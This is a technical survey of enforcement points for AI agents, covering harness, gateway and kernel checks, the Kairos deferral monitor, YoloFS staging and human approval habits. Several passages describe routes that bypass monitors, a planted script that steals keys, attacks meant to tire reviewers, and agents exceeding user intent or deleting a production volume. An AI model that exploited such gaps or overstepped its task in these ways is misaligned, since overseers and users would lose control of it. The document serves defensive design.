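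The trade-off applies to knowledge of the task, but knowledge of the resource is usually best close to the resource. For example, Railway's server had a record that PocketOS's volume belonged to production. In the shop's case, the conversation is the best evidence that a customer asked for a refund, and the payment ledger is the best record of how much the shop has already refunded today. An operator may therefore want to enforce a rule about the customer's request in one place and a rule about the daily total in another.

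Operators can also reduce the trade-off between power and context. AgentBouncer's harness sends the user's task down to the monitor, so a strong position gets more context. A gateway is well informed, and a firewall that forces all traffic through it gives it more power.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

In *guardscope*, published in November 2026, researchers set out to measure how much a check misses because of its position. They list 15 action paths, or technical routes from a model's decision to an effect, in nine families. They based the list on how real harnesses carry out actions, with help from AI models that proposed and reviewed candidates. The paper also describes eight designs, ranging from no control to a check in the kernel.

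For each pair of path and design, the researchers worked out what should happen to an action:

- It is checked if it crosses an enforcement point.
- It is bypassed if it crosses neither an enforcement point nor anything else that blocks it.
- It is prevented if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks the path.

Whether a position catches an action sometimes depends on how the operator has connected the parts. The table shows the number of paths that three of the designs check.

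| Family | Paths | Plain gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations inside the harness's process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spawned processes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct network connections | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Calls to remote tool servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls to local tool servers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool calls made by other tools | 1 | Depends | 0 | 1 |
| Delegation to other agents | 1 | Depends | Depends | 1 |
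| Work handed to another program for later | 1 | 0 | 0 | Depends |
| Effects and messages outside the tool-call system | 3 | 0 (1 depends) | 0 | 3 |
| All families, without the "depends" cases | 15 | 1 | 5 | 13 |

Adding a firewall to the plain gateway to block direct connections prevents one more path. Also routing calls to local tool servers through the gateway raises the number of checked paths from one to three. A policy engine inside the harness checks the same five paths as the harness's permission rules.

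Five paths escape every design except the one in the kernel, one from each of five families: operations inside the harness's process, spawned processes, direct connections, work handed over for later, and effects outside the tool-call system. In each case, the action happens without a new tool call passing through the harness or the gateway. The kernel design's one definite gap is less worrying because it is limited to tools whose effects stay in the harness's own memory.

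These counts don't measure risk. A support agent with five remote tools and no command line may use only one of the 15 paths, so a plain gateway would check everything it does. A coding agent can use most of them. *guardscope* classified more existing systems as gateways than as any other type, and found only one system that enforces policy in the kernel. An operator who buys a gateway for a coding agent may therefore leave most of its paths unchecked.

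### What the test runs confirmed

The researchers then built all eight designs and ran the same 15 actions on each. (The number matches the 15 paths only by coincidence.) No model took part. A script fed the actions to a real harness, so every run was the same. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action and log the refusal, because a control that hadn't finished starting would appear to miss everything.

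A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and the researchers checked each control's log against that record. If a control logged a refusal, for example, the kernel record had to show that the action hadn't happened. This is a better test than counting a product's own log entries, because the log omits actions that never reached the product.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, one type of local tool call, direct operations inside the harness's process, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths, including all those marked "depends", are based on reasoning alone.

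Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened connections or accessed credentials. Checks in the harness covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight, and adding a gateway didn't change this. Two independently written harnesses gave the same results with the plain gateway, which suggests that the results depend on the position rather than on one harness's code.

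ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, produced almost the reverse result. It checked seven of the eight actions that weren't tool calls, allowing six and stopping one. It missed the eighth, a network message of a type its hooks don't cover, and checked none of the tool calls. Eight of the 15 actions therefore went unchecked, even though the derived table shows the kernel position covering 13 of 15 paths. The table describes a kernel check with every hook it could need, while a real product covers only the operations its developers have hooked. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers mention trying.

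According to the table, checks in the harness cover a process that the harness starts, but in the runs, actions that started processes bypassed those checks every time. The test probably started its processes from code already running inside the harness, not through a tool call, which would explain the mismatch. The researchers don't list starting a process through a tool call among the four paths they exercised, so the runs neither confirm nor refute the table's entry.

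That entry also uses a lenient standard. *guardscope* counts a spawned process as checked if the harness checked the command that started it and the process ends before the tool call does, even though that check doesn't cover each thing the process goes on to do. In Zheng and colleagues' coding tests, where scripts hid some of the violations, the three systems that check tool calls detected 34% to 40% of all violations, compared with 77.2% for ActPlane.

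### One policy at four interception points

An operator may use several positions at once and expect the same policy to produce the same decision at each. Shaw tested this in November 2026 with Oathpost, which can intercept an action in a wrapper around the tool, a coding agent's hook, an outbound web proxy or an MCP gateway. All four send the action to the same decision service. Shaw built the system, its test suite and the test cases, so the results are more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as evidence of how other products would perform.

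The tests used 1,540 made-up requests. Shaw sent each one through the wrapper and through every other interception point that could carry it, then compared the decisions, the reasons and the log entries. They matched in all 1,865 comparisons.

| Interception point | Requests compared with the wrapper | Requests it could not carry | Of these, due to the test adapters | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
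| Tool wrapper | Baseline | 0 | – | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 1,188 (77%) | 857 | 43.9 ms |
| Outbound web proxy | 1,173 | 367 (24%) | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 (78%) | 878 | 91.8 ms |

The remaining five requests exposed a fault in the hook. Each contained an unusual kind of value that the hook's preliminary check couldn't process, so the hook never sent the request to the decision service. The other three interception points did send the same requests, and the service denied them. When set to fail closed, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. With Oathpost's default, fail open, the hook returned no answer and left the call to the coding agent's own permission system. An agent could therefore bypass the policy and the decision service, though both were correct, by including such a value in a call's arguments.

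An interception point can't carry a request if it has no way to express information the policy needs. A web request, for example, has no standard field for the chain of people and agents who delegated a task. But the large numbers in the third column are due in large part to the test adapters, the programs that fed requests to each interception point. The adapters for the hook and the gateway didn't supply a network destination, although both products can use one. Excluding requests lost only because of such omissions, the share that each point couldn't carry falls to between 21% and 24%. Shaw worked out this split by reading the code, without running the missing requests. More than half of the requests also tested rules about destinations, so the percentages describe this set of tests, not a typical company's policy.

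Missing information can weaken a policy without causing an error. If a request reaches Oathpost without a destination, a rule that permits only approved destinations counts as "not applicable", and the call can go ahead. An operator who relies on such a rule with a gateway that supplies no destinations therefore has no control over destinations. The log records that the rule didn't apply, but an operator has to read the log to find out.

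Comparing decisions also often misses such losses. Shaw deliberately made the interception points drop the arguments from their requests. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same because the current policy didn't depend on the lost argument. Only comparing the original request with the one that reached the decision service exposed the fault. A company that tested only the decisions could add a €100 refund limit months later and find that its gateway had never passed on the amount.

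### How much delay each position adds

Shaw measured the delays on one laptop. Each delay includes the time to run two policy engines and write the log to a database, so much of it comes from making and recording the decision, whatever the position. The gateway took 52.3 milliseconds longer than the wrapper. It took almost as long to refuse a call as to forward one, which suggests that most of the extra time was the gateway's own processing. The test program ran in the same process as the interception points, which Shaw thinks probably inflated the figures.

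Checks in the kernel add much less delay. With 100 ActPlane rules loaded, the median time to open a file rose from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, and the time to start a program rose from 248 to 317 microseconds. A program may open thousands of files during one tool call, but checking even 28,000 of them would add only about a third of a second.

Zheng and colleagues put one model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so an agent that makes 100 tool calls, one per turn, waits 3 to 17 minutes for the model. Checking all 100 calls at the speed of Shaw's gateway would take about 9 seconds. Delay is therefore rarely a good reason to choose one position over another, unless the check calls a model, as AgentBouncer does.

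Surapani and colleagues are more concerned about the delay. They expect a check to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds if it considers the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument. They warn that operators may respond by skipping checks on low-risk calls or checking calls in batches. Both shortcuts leave gaps that an attacker can look for.

### When a second layer adds coverage

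A second layer adds coverage only if some actions reach it without passing through the first. Let R be the set of all routes to an effect that the operator wants to control, and let C₁ and C₂ be the routes that two layers check. The effect is fully covered if

R ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂

and the second layer adds coverage if C₂ contains a route that C₁ doesn't.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, show how software can verify this condition. Suppose an agent can grant people read access to a code repository through either a dialog box or a command, and the two use different parts of the program. Even a perfect check on the dialog box won't stop the agent from granting access with the command. Zhu and Wang therefore require a list of every route to each type of effect, and verify that each route crosses an enforcement point. Their example covers 12 types of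 effect through five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. Their software rejected all 24 versions in which they had deliberately broken the coverage.

They also tie each approval to one route. An approval for the dialog box isn't valid for the command, because the two may fill in missing details differently. The main weakness is that the software can verify only listed routes. *guardscope*'s kernel sensor could help, because it records operations whether or not their route is listed.

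Combining layers outside the kernel can add coverage as well as information, though *guardscope* claims it adds only information. The claim is true of the five paths that escape all of these layers, but too strong as a general rule. Harness permissions check five other paths. A gateway that also handles local tool servers, behind a firewall, checks three of those same five. The firewall also prevents a sixth path, and the gateway and firewall may catch up to four more, depending on the setup. By the paper's table, combining all three layers could leave only the five paths that escape every layer outside the kernel. A plain gateway adds much less to harness permissions because it definitely checks only remote tool calls, which the harness already covers.

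Combining checks in the harness with checks in the kernel gives the clearest gain. In *guardscope*'s separate runs, checks in the harness covered the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the eight other actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though *guardscope* didn't test the combination. The operator also needs a check at any remote service the agent uses, because ActPlane's hooks don't reach effects inside it.

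Two layers on the same route can still be useful, but only if they make different mistakes, so that one may catch the other's. The mistakes largely differed when Yang combined written rules with a model as judge. If the shop put both an Oathpost hook and an Oathpost gateway in front of its refund tool, the gateway could catch a request that the hook had failed to submit. But both would use the same decision service, so a wrong refund limit would lead to the same wrong decision at both.

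Oathpost's two policy engines have a similar weakness because they share some code, and a fault in that code can make both give the same wrong answer. Shaw introduced hundreds of small faults into the engines, one at a time. In 66% of the faulty versions that would run, the engines gave different answers to at least one request, which would have exposed the fault. Five faults in the shared code were found only because someone had written down the correct answer in advance.

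Every extra layer on a route can also refuse legitimate work. If two checks each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 9.75% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95²).

### Layers that lose information or open a route

A request may change form between two layers, and the second layer may have no way to check whether the change was legitimate. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment request that identifies the merchant by a short name. A gateway approves the payment. Another program then replaces the short name with a bank account number, but the account is an attacker's. At the final check, the signature is valid, the operation is permitted and the amount is right. Each layer works as designed, but none checks that the account belongs to the merchant.

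Zheng and Yang propose making each program prove that any change it makes is legitimate. In this case, a trusted directory would have to sign a statement linking the short name to the account. In their tests, the full system stopped all 2,560 simulated attacks, while the strongest version without some of the protections let 65.6% cause harm. The 65.6% figure is weak evidence about real systems, because the researchers, who run a security company, designed the attacks to exercise the protections they had built. The complete process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, so such proofs needn't be slow.

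Adding a layer can reopen a route that another layer had closed. Singh and Srinivasa ran an agent in a sandbox with no network connection. In their tests, this stopped the attacks but also stopped the agent from uploading legitimate reports. They then added a program outside the sandbox that delivered requests to approved destinations. The reports arrived again, but so did secrets that an injected instruction had told the agent to include, because the program checked each request's destination but not its contents. A further check for known secrets helped, but missed some that appeared in a different form. The experiments show that an operator has to check the combined system for new routes even if each part works as intended, but they were small and used one model, so they don't show how common the problem is.

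Zhou and Zhang make the same point about permissions. An agent's permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it, so a layer that controls sending can't rely on an approval from the layer that controls reading.

### Why "checked" doesn't mean "decided correctly"

*guardscope* counts an action as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, even if the policy there is badly written. When a harmful action gets through, the operator therefore has to find out whether it was checked at all. The fix is a different position or another hook if the action was never checked, and a better rule or more information if the policy wrongly allowed it.

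Zheng and colleagues' tests of ActPlane contain many wrong decisions of this kind. ActPlane mishandled 28 of 114 violations. The researchers showed the evidence to the agent that had written the rules and let it revise them once, after which ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 correctly. Its position hadn't changed, so most of the failures were due to the rules.

Better rules in the kernel wouldn't have been enough to prevent the volume deletion at PocketOS. According to *guardscope*'s table, the kernel position can check direct connections, such as the agent's request to Railway. But in the kernel, a connection to delete a volume would have looked much the same as one to list the company's volumes.

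## Holding an action until more is known

Suppose a developer, Alice, asks a coding agent to set up a project, and the agent finds an online guide that recommends a pre-commit hook, a script that git runs automatically before each commit. Many legitimate projects use such scripts to tidy their code, but an attacker, Eve, wrote this guide, and her script also tries to send Alice's private key to a stranger. Writing Eve's script to disk can look the same as writing a harmless one. A check that refuses all such scripts will break ordinary projects, but if it allows Eve's, the script stays in the project even if another check later stops the key from getting out.

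The example comes from *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which presents Kairos, a monitor that can delay its decision, based on theory more than twenty years old. Kairos lets the agent write the script to a copy of the project and keep working, then decides before the change becomes permanent.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program's steps and end the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. If P(σ) means that the run σ obeys the rule, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, then

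if P(σ) is false, there is an i such that P(σ[..i] τ) is false for every continuation τ

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file:

```
Send     FileRead   FileRead   Send
allow    allow      allow      stop
```

The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

Now take a rule that every payment must be followed by delivery:

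```
pay              breaks the rule if the program ends here
pay   deliver    obeys the rule
```

When the program is about to take a payment, the monitor can't predict whether delivery will follow. If it stops the program, it may prevent an honest sale. If it allows the payment, the program may end before delivering anything, and the monitor can't make it continue. The closest rule it can enforce is that, after taking a payment, the program may do nothing except deliver.

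A monitor of this kind can always enforce a stricter rule than the one the operator wants, but doing so blocks some acceptable runs. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information leaks do this. ActPlane's labels are a recent example.

### Suppressing an action and inserting it later

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor two further powers. It can suppress an action while letting the program believe the action succeeded, and it can insert the action later. They call this kind of monitor an edit automaton. For the payment rule, it would work like this:

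| The program attempts | What takes effect outside |
|---|---|
| pay | Nothing yet |
| deliver | pay, deliver |
| pay | Nothing yet |
| (the program ends) | Nothing |

In the first sale, the customer pays and receives the service, but in the second the customer never pays because the monitor was still holding the payment when the program ended. Databases use the same technique when they save a group of changes only once the whole group is complete.

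An edit automaton can enforce every safety property and many other rules. The main requirement is that an acceptable run keeps reaching points where everything so far obeys the rule, so that the monitor can release the actions it has held. Each delivery is such a point. Some acceptable runs never reach one. For example, a program that must eventually close every file it opens might always open the next file before closing the last. It may never break the rule, but a file is always open, so the monitor could never safely release the latest actions.

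The method also fails when the program needs a real response to continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply. The monitor can't hold the email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Agents are often in this position because they choose their next action after reading the result of the last one.

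### The planted script in Kairos

Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Project files reach the agent through one channel and web traffic through another, and Kairos controls both from outside the machine, so it can work with an agent whose code nobody can modify. It also receives a file change in the same form whether a tool call or a script caused it.

For each effect, Kairos applies the operator's written policy in three steps:

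1. If a rule forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. Kairos checks that the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source. It also checks that the data may go to that destination. If both conditions hold, it releases the effect.
3. In all other cases, it defers the effect.

For example, a request that carries only public data can go to an address that Alice named in her task, but Kairos defers the request if the address came from an email.

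A separate decision-maker, which the researchers call the oracle, later releases or refuses whatever Kairos deferred. It can be a person, another program or a language model. It receives Alice's task, the policy, the record of what the agent did, and the source of each value. Eve's attack then unfolds as follows:

| What happens inside the virtual machine | What Kairos does |
|---|---|
| The agent writes the script from Eve's guide | Defers the change and stores it in a copy of the project |
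| The agent commits some code, and git runs the script | Lets the work continue on the copy |
| The script tries to send Alice's key to Eve | Refuses the request, as the policy requires |
| | Gives the record to the oracle, which discards the script |

The agent still remembers writing the script after Kairos discards it. Kairos therefore reports the refused effects to the agent, so that the agent doesn't continue as if they had happened.

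Waiting helped here because the agent made a commit while the script was on hold. If the agent had finished the task without committing, the script would never have run, and the oracle would have had to judge the script from its text and origin. The prototype may also have to decide early, because it can keep only one group of provisional changes open at a time. Another effect that needs holding can force a decision on the group already open.

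### Which effects can wait

Hempel and colleagues sort effects by how long Kairos can postpone the decision.

| Type of effect | Example | How Kairos holds it | Latest time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stageable | Changing or deleting a project file | Makes the change on a copy | Before the copy's changes reach the real project |
| Stallable | Submitting a form when the agent needs only a confirmation | Keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply | Before the request goes out |
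| Blocking | Fetching a web page | Makes the agent wait | Before the agent can continue |

The prototype treats web requests that fetch something as blocking and those that change something as stallable. This division is rough, because a request to create an order changes the shop's records but may also return an order number that the agent needs for its next step, which a stand-in reply couldn't supply. Fetching a page can also do harm, since an attacker can get the agent to put stolen data in the web address. Because the prototype treats that request as blocking, the oracle has to judge it at once, without later evidence.

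If the shop stalled a refund, the agent would get a stand-in confirmation and might tell the customer that the money was on its way. Because that message depends on the stand-in, Kairos's design requires a decision on the refund before the message goes out. The shop's ledger would also have to reserve the amount of the stalled refund against the daily limit.

Whether an effect is reversible also depends on what the monitor controls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that controls an agent's access to files but not its network connections, so it treats reading a secret as irreversible and asks the user first. Kairos can let the agent read a secret and still block the request that would send it to a stranger. However, it treats the connection to the model's provider as part of the agent, so the provider may receive the secret.

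### What Kairos guarantees

Kairos guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold whatever the agent's motives, even if it makes a mistake or is entirely under an attacker's control, as long as effects have no other way out of the virtual machine and the monitor itself works correctly.

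Kairos doesn't guarantee that it releases the right effects. It treats a value as trusted if the same value appears in trusted text, ignoring capitalization and spaces, so an attacker's value that happens to match is treated as trusted too. If the agent encodes a secret before sending it, Kairos may not detect the secret. An attacker can also deceive the oracle, which has to read some of the attacker's text to judge the effect. However, the oracle can't override a rule that forbids an effect, and Kairos treats a failed or unreadable answer from the oracle as a refusal.

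Hempel and colleagues tested these decisions on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the oracle. The last two rows show systems they tested for comparison. CaMeL has a model write a program for the task and then enforces rules on how data may move through the program.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
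| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, with refusal in place of deferral | No measurable change from 2.7% | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The written policy therefore provided security, and deferral with the oracle restored usefulness. Without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects on its own, and the oracle refused only one of the rest. Each system had a single run, so the small advantage over the undefended agent on ordinary tasks means little. Rankings also depend on the setup. Progent stopped more attacks on the same benchmark when Shi and colleagues tested it with a different model.

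The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from waiting. The strict version removed both the deferral and the oracle, so an oracle that judged each effect immediately might have restored much of the usefulness. The benchmarks also contained no attacks built from individually legitimate steps, the problem that motivated Kairos. Because the benchmarks' tools were simulated, the researchers connected Kairos to them through an adapter, so the attack tests didn't exercise the virtual machine.

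Holding effects was more disruptive in AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks kept 90% of their success rate when they continued past one held effect, and 62% when they continued past two or more. In a third benchmark, where an attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still succeeded were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, which also caused trouble for Trident.

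Kairos added a small delay of about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request, not counting the oracle's time. The oracle increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack.

### Letting the agent undo its own mistakes

YoloFS uses staging to protect against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. It keeps all file changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept its own changes. By default, it also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and return to an earlier state.

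Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The build command looks routine, but the component tries to read the user's private key and changes some files. YoloFS prompts the user about the key and stages the changes. The agent then receives a list of what happened, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different component.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents were as successful with YoloFS as without it and needed fewer answers from the user.

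The researchers also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where they could determine whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss. Git often can't prevent such loss, because it doesn't track every file and the agent can delete the repository's history.

Staging doesn't cover changes made inside a remote service, so YoloFS couldn't have undone the deletion at PocketOS. A service can delay deletions itself, as Railway now does. Kairos could have held the request before it left, but someone or something would still have had to recognize that the agent shouldn't delete the volume.

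### What a person needs in order to approve an action

Human approval also holds an action, with a person in place of the oracle. The person can decide well only if the request shows what will happen. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt from Codex for a job that replaced one word in a file. The prompt displayed a shell script with several checks and commands, though one line could have described the effect. A short command can be even less informative, because someone who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever is in that script.

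A useful request to approve a refund would therefore include the amount, the order, the receiving account, where the account number came from and whether the shop could recover the money. Racioppi proposes displaying the exact call beside the rule that requires approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. It also warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, so the request has to leave some details out.

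A reviewer's approval should cover only what the reviewer saw, just as a permit in Faramesh covers only one exact action. Approval to run a script has to cover the script's contents, because the file can change while the command stays the same. If the reviewer edits the action before approving it, the system should check the edited version against the policy.

Many prompts let the user approve much more than one action. The Codex prompt had an option to allow `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, without asking again. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users had created rules that allow programs such as Python to run any code, and another 5% had allowed every shell command.

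### Approving by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company showed each tester one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

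Anthropic was comparing people with auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. The fall during the session looks like habituation, but it could also arise because testers who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Even so, people missed six in seven dangerous commands, which makes their review a very weak safeguard.

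An attacker could exploit the habit by having the agent make many harmless requests before the harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action.

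People did better in a shorter test with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

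| Permission design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when people were asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated reviewer first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. It chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. People individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a person can reasonably want without having asked for it.

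The automated reviewer correctly passed all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people still approved almost half of them. Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore didn't make people noticeably more selective, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

### Fewer prompts, risk tiers and automated reviewers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of risk. Claude Code allows tools that only read or search, along with anything the user's narrower rules permit. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can normally review those through version control. A language model reviews everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

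The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the review, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewing model directly. But the reviewing model may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

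A blocked agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop and get a person's approval. The reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes it harder to approve a leak without thinking.

In the experiment with paid testers, human review would have added little to the automated reviewer. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that it allowed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough to get careful attention, unlike the routine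 prompts in the experiment.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections may be about quality rather than safety. Approving a plan also doesn't approve each exact action, so a check still has to compare later tool calls with the plan.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes further measures, including adding deliberate friction to keep reviewers engaged, monitoring for poor-quality approvals, and not assigning reviews to people who would benefit from approval. For the shop, the last measure could mean that a clerk whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly doesn't approve the large refunds.
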